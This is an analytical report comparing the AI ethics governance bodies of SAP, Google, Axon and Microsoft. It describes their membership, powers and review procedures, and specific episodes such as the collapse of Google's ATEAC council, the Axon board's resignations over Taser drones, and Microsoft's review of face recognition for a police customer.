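# SAP's AI ethics panel and committee compared with the ethics boards of Google, Microsoft and Axon

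## What are SAP's ethics panel and committee, and what can each of them decide?

SAP is a software company based in Walldorf, Germany. It sells programs that other organisations use to run their accounts, supply chains, purchasing and personnel records, and it has had a unit working on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014. Few individuals buy anything from SAP, but its software handles data about many employees, job applicants and customers of the organisations that use it. In 2018 the company counted more than 400,000 client organisations.

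An ethics board here means any body that a company sets up to judge or advise on the ethics of its AI, whatever its official name. An internal board consists of the company's own staff, who depend on the company for their careers. An external board brings in people from universities, public life or other firms, who know the products less well than staff do but have less to lose by objecting. A binding board can stop a product, whereas a company may ignore an advisory board. Even without a veto, a board can delay a product if the rules require its review first. Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing, meaning making a show of policing their own ethics to win trust or avoid regulation, look closely at a board's membership and powers.

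SAP's AI Ethics Advisory Panel (the advisory panel) consists of outsiders, and its AI Ethics Steering Committee (the steering committee) consists of senior SAP managers. Nearly all the evidence on how they work comes from SAP's own policies, handbooks, press releases and training pages, which are good evidence of the rules but much weaker evidence of how SAP applies them.

### The launch in September 2018

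SAP announced the panel on 18 September 2018, together with seven guiding principles for AI on topics such as human rights, bias, transparency and data protection. Inquirer Technology's *German firm's 7 commandments for ethical AI* (2018) credited the principles to a group that included engineers, theologians, political scientists and bio-ethicists. SAP credited them, in their published text, to a steering committee of nine of its senior leaders. The news report may have confused the panel with the committee, since the theologian sat on the panel.

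In its press release SAP named five panel members:

- Peter Dabrock, professor of theology and ethics at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg
- Henning Kagermann, chairman of the trustees of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering
- Susan Liautaud, lecturer in public policy and law at Stanford and head of her own consultancy
- Helen Nissenbaum, professor of information science at Cornell Tech
- Nicholas Wright, a consultant with posts in bioethics at Georgetown University and in neuroscience at University College London

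Kagermann was hardly an outsider. He had been SAP's chief executive until 2009, though SAP introduced him only by his posts at acatech.

Five years later, the list in SAP's report on that year's panel meeting again had five names (SAP, 2023). Dabrock, Liautaud and Wright were still on it. Kagermann and Nissenbaum had been replaced by Paul Twomey, a founding figure of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who heads the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria. SAP wrote that the panelists "included" these five, so there may have been others who missed the meeting.

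When the panel launched, the technology news site The Register acknowledged in *SAP claims to be first Euro biz to get seriously ethical* (2018) that several members had solid computing credentials, but found "no one with a background in AI" among them. Knowledge of machine learning was to come from inside SAP, through the steering committee. As a criticism of the members' qualifications, this is only partly fair, because a person can ask who a system might harm without being able to build one. But the panel still needs someone to explain what the system does, and if only SAP can do so, the panel sees each product as SAP describes it. The newer members did not obviously bring AI expertise. Twomey comes from internet governance, and Ruttkamp-Bloem is a philosopher who chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

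According to SAP's press release, the panel "will ensure the adoption of the principles" and develop them further with the steering committee, but SAP announced no power that would let the panel make anyone adopt them. On a slide from three years later, SAP (2021) described the panel's members as experts who "advise SAP" and gave the committee the job of "enforcing" the principles. SAP's first binding rules, the *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022), require the committee to "align with and obtain insights from" the panel and give the panel no other role. SAP probably overstated the panel's role in the press release and never gave it any power of enforcement, rather than taking that power away later.

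### The escalation route of 2022

The 2022 policy took effect on 1 January of that year. SAP reviews AI by use case, meaning one specific application, such as ranking job applicants. When someone suspects that a use case breaches the policy, the case can be escalated through five levels.

1. The employee raises it with their own business unit, which SAP calls the "L1 unit". A mere doubt is enough.
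2. If the unit cannot decide, or questions remain, the employee writes to the AI Ethics Office, a coordinating office that the chief sustainability officer's team ran at the time.
3. The office convenes the steering committee, which reviews the use case and advises the employee on how the policy affects it.
4. If the committee cannot reach a decision, the case may go to the Sustainability Council for "final arbitration". The council consists of senior leaders from all parts of the company, and the steering committee is formally one of its sub-committees.
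5. Where a case has wider implications for SAP as a company, the committee's or the council's recommendation may go on to the Executive Board, which must then allow or prohibit the use case.

An employee who wants to stay anonymous can use SAP's whistleblower channel instead, which also leads to the steering committee.

Everyone in this escalation process works for SAP. The advisory panel is not part of the process. No one has to consult it about a case, and the policy gives it no way to take up a case on its own initiative.

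It is unclear how much authority the steering committee has over business units. One of its duties is to prepare a case for the Sustainability Council when it has an "unresolvable" conflict with a business unit over its guidance, which suggests that the guidance alone does not bind the unit. But SAP also says that a system "shall not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found. SAP did not specify who decides this, and the words "in that form" allow the team to return with another version.

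The escalation process also had a gap at its first step. A case entered the process only when somebody raised a concern, and a team that saw no problem in its own product had no reason to raise one.

### A feature that ranks job applicants

SAP addressed that gap by requiring every AI project to go through a screening. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023) explains the process to the company's developers. Suppose, for example, a team at SuccessFactors, SAP's personnel software, wants to add a feature that reads the applications for a vacancy and ranks the applicants for a recruiter.

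The team begins with a risk classification form, and the form begins with the red lines, the uses of AI that SAP prohibits outright. In 2023 these were:

- surveillance that targets people in order to abuse their rights
- discrimination
- re-identifying people in anonymised data
- manipulation
- undermining public debate or elections
- intentional harm to users or others
- damage to the environment

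A team has to stop at once if its use case is "built for these purposes". The ranking feature is built to save recruiters time, so it does not cross the red line on discrimination, even if it puts women or older applicants at the bottom. As worded, the red line is a much better safeguard against deliberate discrimination than against discrimination that arises as a side effect.

SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, an article focused on the company's head of AI ethics, Sebastian Wieczorek, gives the exclusion of underrepresented groups from jobs as the best-known example of discrimination by software. A system that learns from past hiring decisions can learn the prejudice in them and apply it to far more people than any single recruiter could.

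The second half of the form is meant to catch such cases. Its questions cover whether the use case processes personal data, processes sensitive data such as religion or biometrics, makes automated decisions, could harm individuals, or belongs to a high-risk field. One "yes" makes a use case high-risk, as SAP explained when it updated the handbook in 2024. Job applications contain personal data, and employment is on the list of high-risk fields, so the ranking feature is high-risk on two counts. It might well avoid a "yes" on automated decisions, because the 2023 handbook exempts "any recommender system" and the team could argue that a ranking only recommends, but the other two answers would still make it high-risk. If the team built the feature on generative AI, that alone would be enough, because in 2023 SAP regarded every generative use case as high-risk.

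The team now sends its form to the AI Ethics Office, which checks the classification, and the case goes to the steering committee. The team may not develop, deploy or sell the feature any further until the committee has assessed it, and the committee may ask for changes. Whatever the committee decides, the handbook would also require the team to use training data that is as representative as possible, take measures to detect bias, ensure that a human can always overrule the system, and explain automated decisions simply, as far as is practical. If the SuccessFactors managers rejected the committee's guidance, the dispute could go to the Sustainability Council and perhaps to the Executive Board.

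The advisory panel would consider the feature only if someone at SAP put it on a meeting's agenda. The committee has little control over how the feature is used after the sale. Under SAP's policy, the customer is responsible for each specific use, though SAP reserves the right to act if a customer violates its principles. An employer who rejects every applicant ranked below tenth has turned a recommendation into an automatic decision, and SAP may never learn of it.

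### Advise, recommend or approve?

SAP's documents differ on what the committee does with a high-risk case. The strongest wording is on an SAP training page that was online in May 2026, and one of the weakest is in the 2024 article on the handbook.

| Date | Document | The steering committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | SAP's guiding principles | "will serve to advise our teams" |
| 2021 | SAP's slide | "developing, enforcing, and operationalizing" the principles |
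| January 2022 | SAP's policy, version 1.0 | advises employees and guides business units; one line sends it selected cases for "deliberation and decision" |
| August 2023 | Lombana Diaz and colleagues | must assess a high-risk case before work continues |
| 2024 | SAP's article on the updated handbook | reviews the case and will "recommend" any further action |
| May 2026 | SAP's training page | "Approves high-risk use cases" |

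Different people at SAP were probably describing much the same procedure with different degrees of care. The order of the descriptions doesn't suggest that the committee slowly gained power, because "enforcing" comes before "recommend" and the 2023 handbook already included the phrase "processes for approval".

Since August 2023 at the latest, SAP's rules have required the committee to assess a high-risk case before it can proceed, so it is fairly clear that the committee can delay such cases. It is much less certain whether it can refuse one permanently. A body that approves cases can presumably also reject them, and the same training page states that high-risk cases "may be escalated or stopped", but not by whom. However, that page is a summary for learners, and the 2022 policy, which bound all employees, left unresolved disputes to the Sustainability Council and the most serious cases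 to the Executive Board.

A companion page by SAP, also online in May 2026, gives another reason not to rely on the training material. It describes the committee and the advisory panel as reviewing high-risk scenarios together. That would give the panel a role in individual cases, but neither the 2022 policy nor the 2023 flow chart includes such a step. The page was also out of date in at least one respect, because it described SAP's certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as still in progress when SAP had already announced it by March. The account of joint reviews may reflect a real change in the panel's work, or it may be loosely worded. Either way, a panel that meets twice a year could look at only a handful of products.

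### The panel's meeting in 2023

The only panel meeting that SAP has described at any length was a two-day meeting in Walldorf in 2023. The panel's sponsor was Thomas Saueressig, the Executive Board member in charge of product engineering, whose teams built the products under discussion. The office of the chief sustainability officer, Daniel Schmid, chaired the meeting. Schmid explained that his office runs the governance process "to guarantee independent oversight of AI ethics at SAP", although the office is itself part of the company. It is unclear how often the panel meets, because SAP wrote in the same report that the panel convenes twice a year and that this was an "annual meeting".

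On the first day the panel reviewed use cases for generative AI, which SAP's customers were then eager to have. The members asked whether the software really protects a person's identity, whether users know what an application can and cannot do, who is liable when it gets something wrong, and whether the added revenue comes with more risk to customers' data. These questions show that the panel sometimes looks at particular applications. SAP did not publish the answers or name a use case that changed as a result. On the second day the panel discussed SAP's strategy for generative AI, human rights, and staff training. It concluded that SAP's governance framework was well placed to handle the ethical challenges of generative AI. The panel's detailed findings went to the steering committee and the Executive Board, and SAP published a summary on its news site.

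The summary came with an interview in which Ruttkamp-Bloem spoke warmly of SAP. "The SAP team that the panel interacts with doesn't actually need the panel!" she said, because the team already understood ideas such as structural bias. She also said that SAP, unlike other companies she had advised, will pause a project and rethink it if certain ethical concerns come up.

The second remark matters more because it is the closest thing to evidence from someone not on SAP's payroll that SAP's process has consequences. It is still weak evidence, since she was speaking to SAP's own news service about a company she advises, and she named no project. In her example of SAP listening to the panel, members had discussed at the 2022 meeting how SAP might talk to its staff about AI ethics, and how teams would feel if their projects had to be paused. SAP responded with an online course and a series of internal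 talks. The documented effect of the panel's advice is therefore on training, and no product is known to have changed because of it.

### The rules and the people in 2026

SAP has rewritten its policy twice since 2022. The second version, which followed UNESCO's Recommendation, came in September 2024, according to SAP in Technology Magazine (2025). The third took effect on 15 June 2026.

In version 3.0, SAP (2026) dropped its red line on environmental damage and tightened the one on surveillance. The 2022 policy had asked for "minimum to no explicit damage to the environment", the 2023 handbook made the environment one of three categories of red line, and the 2024 article still listed it. Only two categories remain, personal freedom and society. Sustainability is still one of SAP's ten principles, which guide a team's work but can't stop it the way a red line does. The old surveillance ban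 applied only when the purpose was to disregard or abuse human rights, which few customers would admit. The new ban drops that condition and names emotion recognition. SAP also prohibits social scoring, the moral grading of people by their behaviour or predicted traits. That ban could affect the applicant-ranking feature if it tried to infer someone's character from their social life, but not if it compared qualifications.

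The new version also covers AI that SAP buys from suppliers and then embeds, resells or uses internally, whereas the 2022 policy dealt mainly with systems that SAP had developed. It now makes customers "solely responsible" for using the systems lawfully and for their intended purpose. Version 3.0 has a separate chapter on the governance bodies and the impact assessment, so SAP may have changed the five levels described above, which are the 2022 rules.

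The current *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2026) dates from May and already follows the third version. Every use case must undergo an impact assessment at the start of development, and high-risk cases have "necessary approval processes". Employees with a concern still go to their managers first and then to the AI Ethics Office. People outside SAP who are affected by a system can report a concern anonymously through an online tool called SpeakOut. An applicant who suspects that the software ranked them unfairly could therefore complain directly to SAP, if they knew it was SAP's.

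As for the people, SAP listed eleven members of the steering committee on its website in March 2026. They were the heads or chiefs of:

- design
- revenue for SAP Business AI
- data protection
- government affairs and social responsibility
- the customer data office
- sustainability
- audit and risk
- corporate strategy
- commercial legal affairs
- AI
- quality management

Four of the eleven members have jobs that involve finding problems: the data protection officer, the chief of audit and risk, the lawyer and the head of quality. The revenue chief is responsible for selling the products that come up for review, and the head of AI is responsible for building them. One argument for including these two is that they are more likely to carry out a decision they helped to make. Their membership also means that the committee weighs commercial interests before a case reaches the Executive Board.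 None of the eleven has a title in human resources, although SAP mentioned that department when it described the committee in 2018, and its staff might have useful advice on ranking applicants.

The same web page mentions the advisory panel but names none of its members. The list from 2023 appears to be the latest SAP has made public, so it is not clear who sits on the panel today. SAP also does not appear to have published how many cases the committee has reviewed, how many it sent back for changes, or how many, if any, it stopped.

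## Why did Google's council end and most of Axon's board resign?

SAP's website still mentioned its advisory panel in 2026, eight years after the launch. Google's external council lasted nine days. Axon, an American maker of police equipment, had its board for four years before most of the members resigned. Google's and Axon's bodies were both advisory, like SAP's panel. The end of Google's council and the resignations at Axon are well documented because they happened in public.

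### Nine days in 2019

*Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) traces Google's council partly to a staff protest. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone images and could make drone strikes more accurate. Google then said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles. Six months later it said it would add an external advisory group to its internal reviews.

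Google announced the group, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), on 26 March 2019. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) introduced eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
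- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI and psychology at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at the University of Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, an automation company working in energy and defence
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
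- De Kai, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology

Google planned four council meetings in 2019, starting in April, and a published report on the discussions. It wanted the council's advice on difficult subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council had no veto, as Bloomberg noted in *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week*.

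Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and rights in AI, and he declined to explain further.

On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, and what they called her anti-trans and anti-immigrant views. By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed. *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reports an argument from one of the letter's drafters that when AI fails, it fails the same people the Heritage Foundation's policies harm. Some systems, for instance, misidentify transgender people.

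Gibbens also drew objections. Before founding Trumbull, she had managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a US military drone, according to the biography Google (2019) supplied. This made her a provocative choice to people who had just fought Project Maven.

Bryson's defence of James on Twitter did not help much. She wrote that she knew "worse about one of the other people" on the council, and that when she had questioned Google's associations, the company had told her it needed diversity to convince society broadly, including Republicans. Google may therefore have chosen James partly to placate conservatives, who were then accusing it of bias in its search results.

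On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council, as Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. In a note added to its announcement, Google wrote that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. Nearly 2,500 employees had signed the petition by then.

A week later, in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused Google of giving in to "a rage mob". She wrote that she had looked forward to testing her views on people who disagreed with her, and that the other members had lost the chance to question her about them.

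### The meeting that never took place

*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) gives the best account of what the council would have done. Google had drafted a face recognition policy and wanted the members to "stress test" it at their first meeting. Google's staff told Bryson they had set aside an entire day for this, at least a quarter of the time they expected from the council. Bryson wanted to know whether the policy also covered learning about people in other ways, such as from their posture, their laughter, or how they use a pen on a tablet.

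Google told Bryson that it had looked for people from varied backgrounds who knew things its own staff did not, and who would speak bluntly but also listen. She thought it had found them. She believed everyone would be less safe without the meeting, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf the protesters had attacked the council. She also objected to the label "ethics board", because Google had never intended the council to control its executives and did not need every member to know about ethics.

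Bryson's account is good evidence that Google had real work ready for the council, though she was defending a body she had agreed to join. It is less clear whether Google would have changed the policy. Its executives had already decided in 2018 to hold back a general-purpose face-recognition service, so the council would have joined a discussion already well under way. Google also picked the first topic itself, although its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had said in ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* that he wanted to see what agenda the members would set.

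### The wrong members or too little power?

In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, some experts blamed the people Google had chosen, and others blamed the council's lack of power. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher at the institute Data & Society, thought Google had "misread the room" by appointing James for the sake of diverse viewpoints. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity organisation Project Include, criticised Google for not telling the members who they would be working with. Bryson did remember an email that "finally revealed" the names, but she had put off looking up the other members.

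Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, argued instead that such a group needs the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper called a seat on the council "unpaid, toothless", as quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*.

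The choice of members explains the collapse of Google's council much better than its lack of a veto. The protest began within days of the names appearing, before the council had given any advice that Google could ignore, and its main demand was the removal of one member. Axon's board had no veto either, and it worked for four years. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council fits both explanations, since he never said what was wrong with the forum.

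The council's lack of power helps explain why Google could drop it so easily. No product needed its approval, and Google could close it with a short note. Google would have angered conservatives by removing James and its own staff by keeping her. Closing the council also risked conservative support, since James asked why conservatives should now defend Google against "anti-business policies", but Google evidently thought the risk worth taking.

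### Google after the council

Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions", but it does not appear to have set up another external council. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google described taking feedback from outside experts, policymakers and civil society. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), it cited work with Business for Social Responsibility, an outside organisation that helped it establish what counts as acceptable surveillance. This is the kind of arrangement in which Google chooses both the adviser and the question.

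Google's own staff continued to make the decisions. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three tiers of review, with product teams at the bottom, specialised committees in the middle and a council of senior executives at the top. This council, the Advanced Technology Review Council, was already deciding cases in 2018, so it did not replace ATEAC, despite the similar name. Google says its cloud division paused the development of custom AI for judging creditworthiness after a committee found that such a product could disadvantage people by race or gender.

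Google has since changed the principles that ATEAC was supposed to help apply. It had pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Both pledges were still in its 2022 report, but Google removed them on 4 February 2025, the news agency AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

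Google's *Responsible AI* has three broad tenets, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and no list of excluded uses. The company now promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. A weapons project that the old rule would have excluded can now go ahead if Google judges that it passes this test. Google said it made the change because of a global competition for leadership in AI, which it believed democracies should win. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to a post that did not mention the dropped promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

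ATEAC probably would not have prevented this. Google had appointed it for 2019 only, and even a renewed council could have done no more than object.

### Axon's board and the advice it gave

Axon, an Arizona company called Taser until 2017, makes Taser electroshock weapons, police body cameras and an online system for storing evidence. It claims that more than 95 per cent of US state and local law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. If so, one decision about a camera can affect policing across most of the country.

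Axon had an AI ethics board from 2018 to advise it on the ethical implications of its products. The members were experts in AI, privacy, policing, civil liberties and public policy, and the chair was Barry Friedman, a law professor who founded the Policing Project at New York University. Axon could reject the board's advice, but Friedman said the board's operating principles required the company to consult it. The board also published reports on its work.

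In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice and announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras. Nine members listed further results in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had supported legislation on licence plate readers, set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products, and withdrawn a tool that collected data from social media. The members had some reason to think well of their own work but, since they were resigning in protest, little reason to flatter Axon. They also said that the company had rejected their advice at other times.

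### The Taser drone

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had imagined drones armed with Tasers in a 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. His company brought a version of the idea to the board more than a year before the resignations. Police would use a drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise shoot. The board worried that police would misuse the drone and resort to force more often, and that this would mainly harm communities that were already overpoliced.

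In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

In late May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) described how the drones would wait in ceiling units that looked like smoke detectors. If a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would take control of one remotely and fire its darts at the attacker, or ram him if the darts failed.

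Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another armed person, and that the country needed something better. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers. He told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). He said he wanted to go public because the idea belonged in the debate on school safety.

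The board had never considered drones for mass shootings, and Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting it. The plan also relied on cameras streaming from schools in real time, and the board had warned Axon for years against such constant surveillance. The nine members saw "no realistic chance" that the drone would solve mass shootings, and many of them felt that Axon was exploiting a tragedy. Friedman did not dispute that school shootings were a crisis, but pointed out that Axon would need a couple of years to have a product ready. This is a good reply to Smith's case for urgency, because a few weeks of consultation would not have delayed help for anyone.

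### Which came first, the halt or the resignations?

Smith soon said that Axon was "pausing work on this project". MPR News reports that he said this on Monday 6 June, after nine members had resigned. Barrett dates it to Sunday 5 June, and the members' statement to Monday 6 June.

Barrett's order is probably right for the public announcements. The members' statement of 6 June doesn't mention a halt and treats the drone as a live project, which suggests that they wrote it before they knew about the pause. But when Smith announced the pause, he regretted that some members had "chosen to withdraw", so he must have known that people were leaving. EFF (2022), the digital rights group that employed Jennifer Lynch, one of the nine, wrote that her resignation was "formally announced" on 6 June, so she may have told Axon earlier. Most likely, members told Axon they were going, Axon announced the pause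 on Sunday, and the nine published their reasons on Monday.

On this reading, the resignations may well have contributed to the halt, even though the public heard of the halt first. Smith was also under pressure from board members, who had criticised the plan publicly as soon as he announced it, and from people who had questioned him about it on Reddit. He said the discussion had given Axon a "deeper appreciation" of the issues, and complained that members had left before the company could address their questions.

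Sources also differ on the board's size. It had 13 members according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), and 12 according to Barrett and The Markup. The 8 to 4 vote adds up to 12, but would also fit a board of 13 if one member did not vote. Depending on the board's size, three or four members stayed.

### Axon since 2022

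In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. It advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. Axon did not directly answer whether the council was advising it on armed drones.

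The former members published their own report in January 2023. They recommended that police forces use Taser drones only with local lawmakers' approval, that the drones meet thresholds for accuracy and safety, and that a human always make the decision to fire.

Axon had not given up on Taser drones. In April 2023 it wrote about exploring robots with "less-lethal" equipment over a longer period, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero already sold machines that could startle people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. The purchase made Axon better able to build an armed drone, but it does not prove that Axon was building one. The company said that it had shipped no Taser drones, that the concept was at an early stage, and that it would never make lethal drones.

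Some shareholders were also unhappy. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, asked shareholders to vote to end the project, and complained that Smith had still not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied with an estimate that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings. The company gave The Markup no details of the analysis when asked, though the estimate would be a strong argument for the drone if it held up.

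Axon then returned to face recognition. On 3 December 2025, up to 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, were due to begin testing body cameras that can recognise faces, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The force was the first in the world to test Axon's version. The cameras look for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, as the Associated Press reported in Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). The list includes people the authorities have flagged as violent, armed or likely to escape.

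In the Daily Herald's version of the story, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. He said testing outside the United States would help Axon strengthen oversight and prepare for later evaluations, including American ones. In the Sentinel Colorado version, Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval even for a trial, and the police disagreed, according to news reports collected in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*.

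It is unclear what the trial found, or whether Axon's advisory council reviewed it beforehand. Axon has meanwhile kept trying to sell cameras in Canada. In *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras*, Azizi Kashi (2026) reported in August that the company was lobbying the federal government and four provinces about body cameras in general, and that it had signed a contract with Toronto in late 2025 without competitive bidding.

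### What differed

Google closed its council, ATEAC, after employees and outsiders objected to the advisers, while most of Axon's board resigned because they objected to what the company was doing. After four years on the board, the Axon members could reveal the vote, describe the narrower plan they had reviewed, and accuse Axon of breaking its commitment to consult them. If ATEAC's members had resigned together in its first week, they would have had no such evidence, because Google had not yet shown them anything.

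Publicity made both companies change course within days, whereas the board's 8 to 4 vote had not stopped Axon from announcing a more ambitious drone. But board members can resign in protest only once. Friedman had already left the board by the time Axon put face recognition on a body camera, so he took his objections to a reporter.

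## What does Microsoft's internal Aether Committee do?

Microsoft's Aether Committee, whose name stands for "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research", consists of Microsoft staff. Google's and Axon's boards drew their members from outside the company, so Aether is the closest of the three to SAP's steering committee. Nearly all the evidence on how Aether works comes from Microsoft or the committee's chair, and it needs the same caution as SAP's documents.

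Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. The same page calls 2017 the committee's "first year", perhaps because they set it up late in 2016 and it began work a few months later. Horvitz has chaired it.

The members are specialists in research, engineering, ethics, law and policy, whereas SAP's committee consists mostly of department heads. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a two-page summary from 2020, lists six working groups:

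- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- explaining what AI systems do and why
- reliability and safety
- interaction between people and AI
- good engineering practice

The groups write guidance and also build software. One of their tools, FairLearn, helps developers find and reduce bias in their systems.

### Who advises and who decides

In 2019 Aether helped to create a permanent department, the Office of Responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel, runs it. Microsoft explains in its training material how the two bodies and the company's top executives divide the work:

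| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Aether Committee | Advises senior executives, the Office of Responsible AI and product teams |
| Office of Responsible AI | Sets company-wide rules and manages the review of sensitive cases |
| Senior Leadership Team | Sets the AI principles and makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases |

Aether has no formal power to stop a product, but it has had some influence on the rules. Its experts helped Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI write the Responsible AI Standard, which the company's developers have to follow.

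Microsoft told the OECD in its report under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that the office also defines "restricted uses". Microsoft has added restricted uses to cover everything the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. Restricted uses are Microsoft's closest equivalent to SAP's red lines.

### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

Microsoft calls a use of AI sensitive if using or misusing the system could:

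- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to credit, a job or healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

Aether's working group on sensitive uses proposed these criteria in 2017, and they have changed little since. SAP's hypothetical feature for ranking job applicants would meet the first one.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, another part of the training material, sets out what happens next.

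1. An employee who thinks a use case meets one of the criteria reports it through a central online tool. Salespeople can do this as well as developers.
2. The report goes to the local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who explains and promotes Microsoft's AI rules on top of a full-time job.
3. The Champ investigates together with the Office of Responsible AI and the team that wants to build or sell the system. They gather the facts, assess the effects on individuals and society, and check whether guidance from an earlier case already covers this one.
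4. If there is no such guidance, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group, which recommends how to deal with the risks.
5. A case that needs further escalation goes to the full Aether Committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team. The executives decide novel cases with a high impact.
6. The Champ and the Office of Responsible AI advise the team on what to change. They may suggest technical measures, staff training or a narrower project, and they have sometimes advised teams not to proceed.

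The third step gives the working group more influence than its advisory status suggests, because its guidance on one case can settle later cases that it never sees. But the process is weak at the start, since it depends on an employee noticing and reporting a problem, as SAP's escalation route did in 2022. The Champs are also not very independent. Managers in the engineering and sales organisations nominate them, and Microsoft wants them to focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing".

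### Face recognition for a police customer

Microsoft illustrates the process with a request from an unnamed law enforcement agency. The agency wanted to add face recognition to its existing identity checks for three uses: checking drivers at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three for review. After the Champ discussed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales staff and the customer, all three uses went to Aether's working group.

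The group judged each use separately and decided that Microsoft would not support use at traffic stops. It considered this use premature because nobody could yet sufficiently limit the harm from the technology's mistakes. Microsoft adds that identifying people in uncontrolled surroundings can lead to wrongful arrests, and that studies have found more errors for women and minorities, who might then be detained more often. Microsoft explained the problem to the agency, which dropped the idea.

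For the two uses inside prisons, the group allowed a trial version, or proof of concept. Humans had to keep appropriate control of the system, the agency had to train its staff, and the agency and Microsoft had to exchange feedback. The agency also had to go back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. Microsoft doesn't explain why prisons were acceptable, but presumably it was because a prison can control the lighting and camera angle and already knows who its prisoners are. Prisoners can't easily refuse a scan, and none of the published conditions deals with consent.

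It is not quite clear what Microsoft turned down, because Microsoft first describes the roadside use as checking drivers' identities and later as looking for "persons of interest". The software can check an identity by comparing a driver's face with one licence photograph, but to find wanted people it has to compare the face with everyone on a list, which creates many more chances of a false match. The refusal is easier to justify if the agency wanted to search for wanted people. Axon likewise kept face recognition off its body cameras in 2019.

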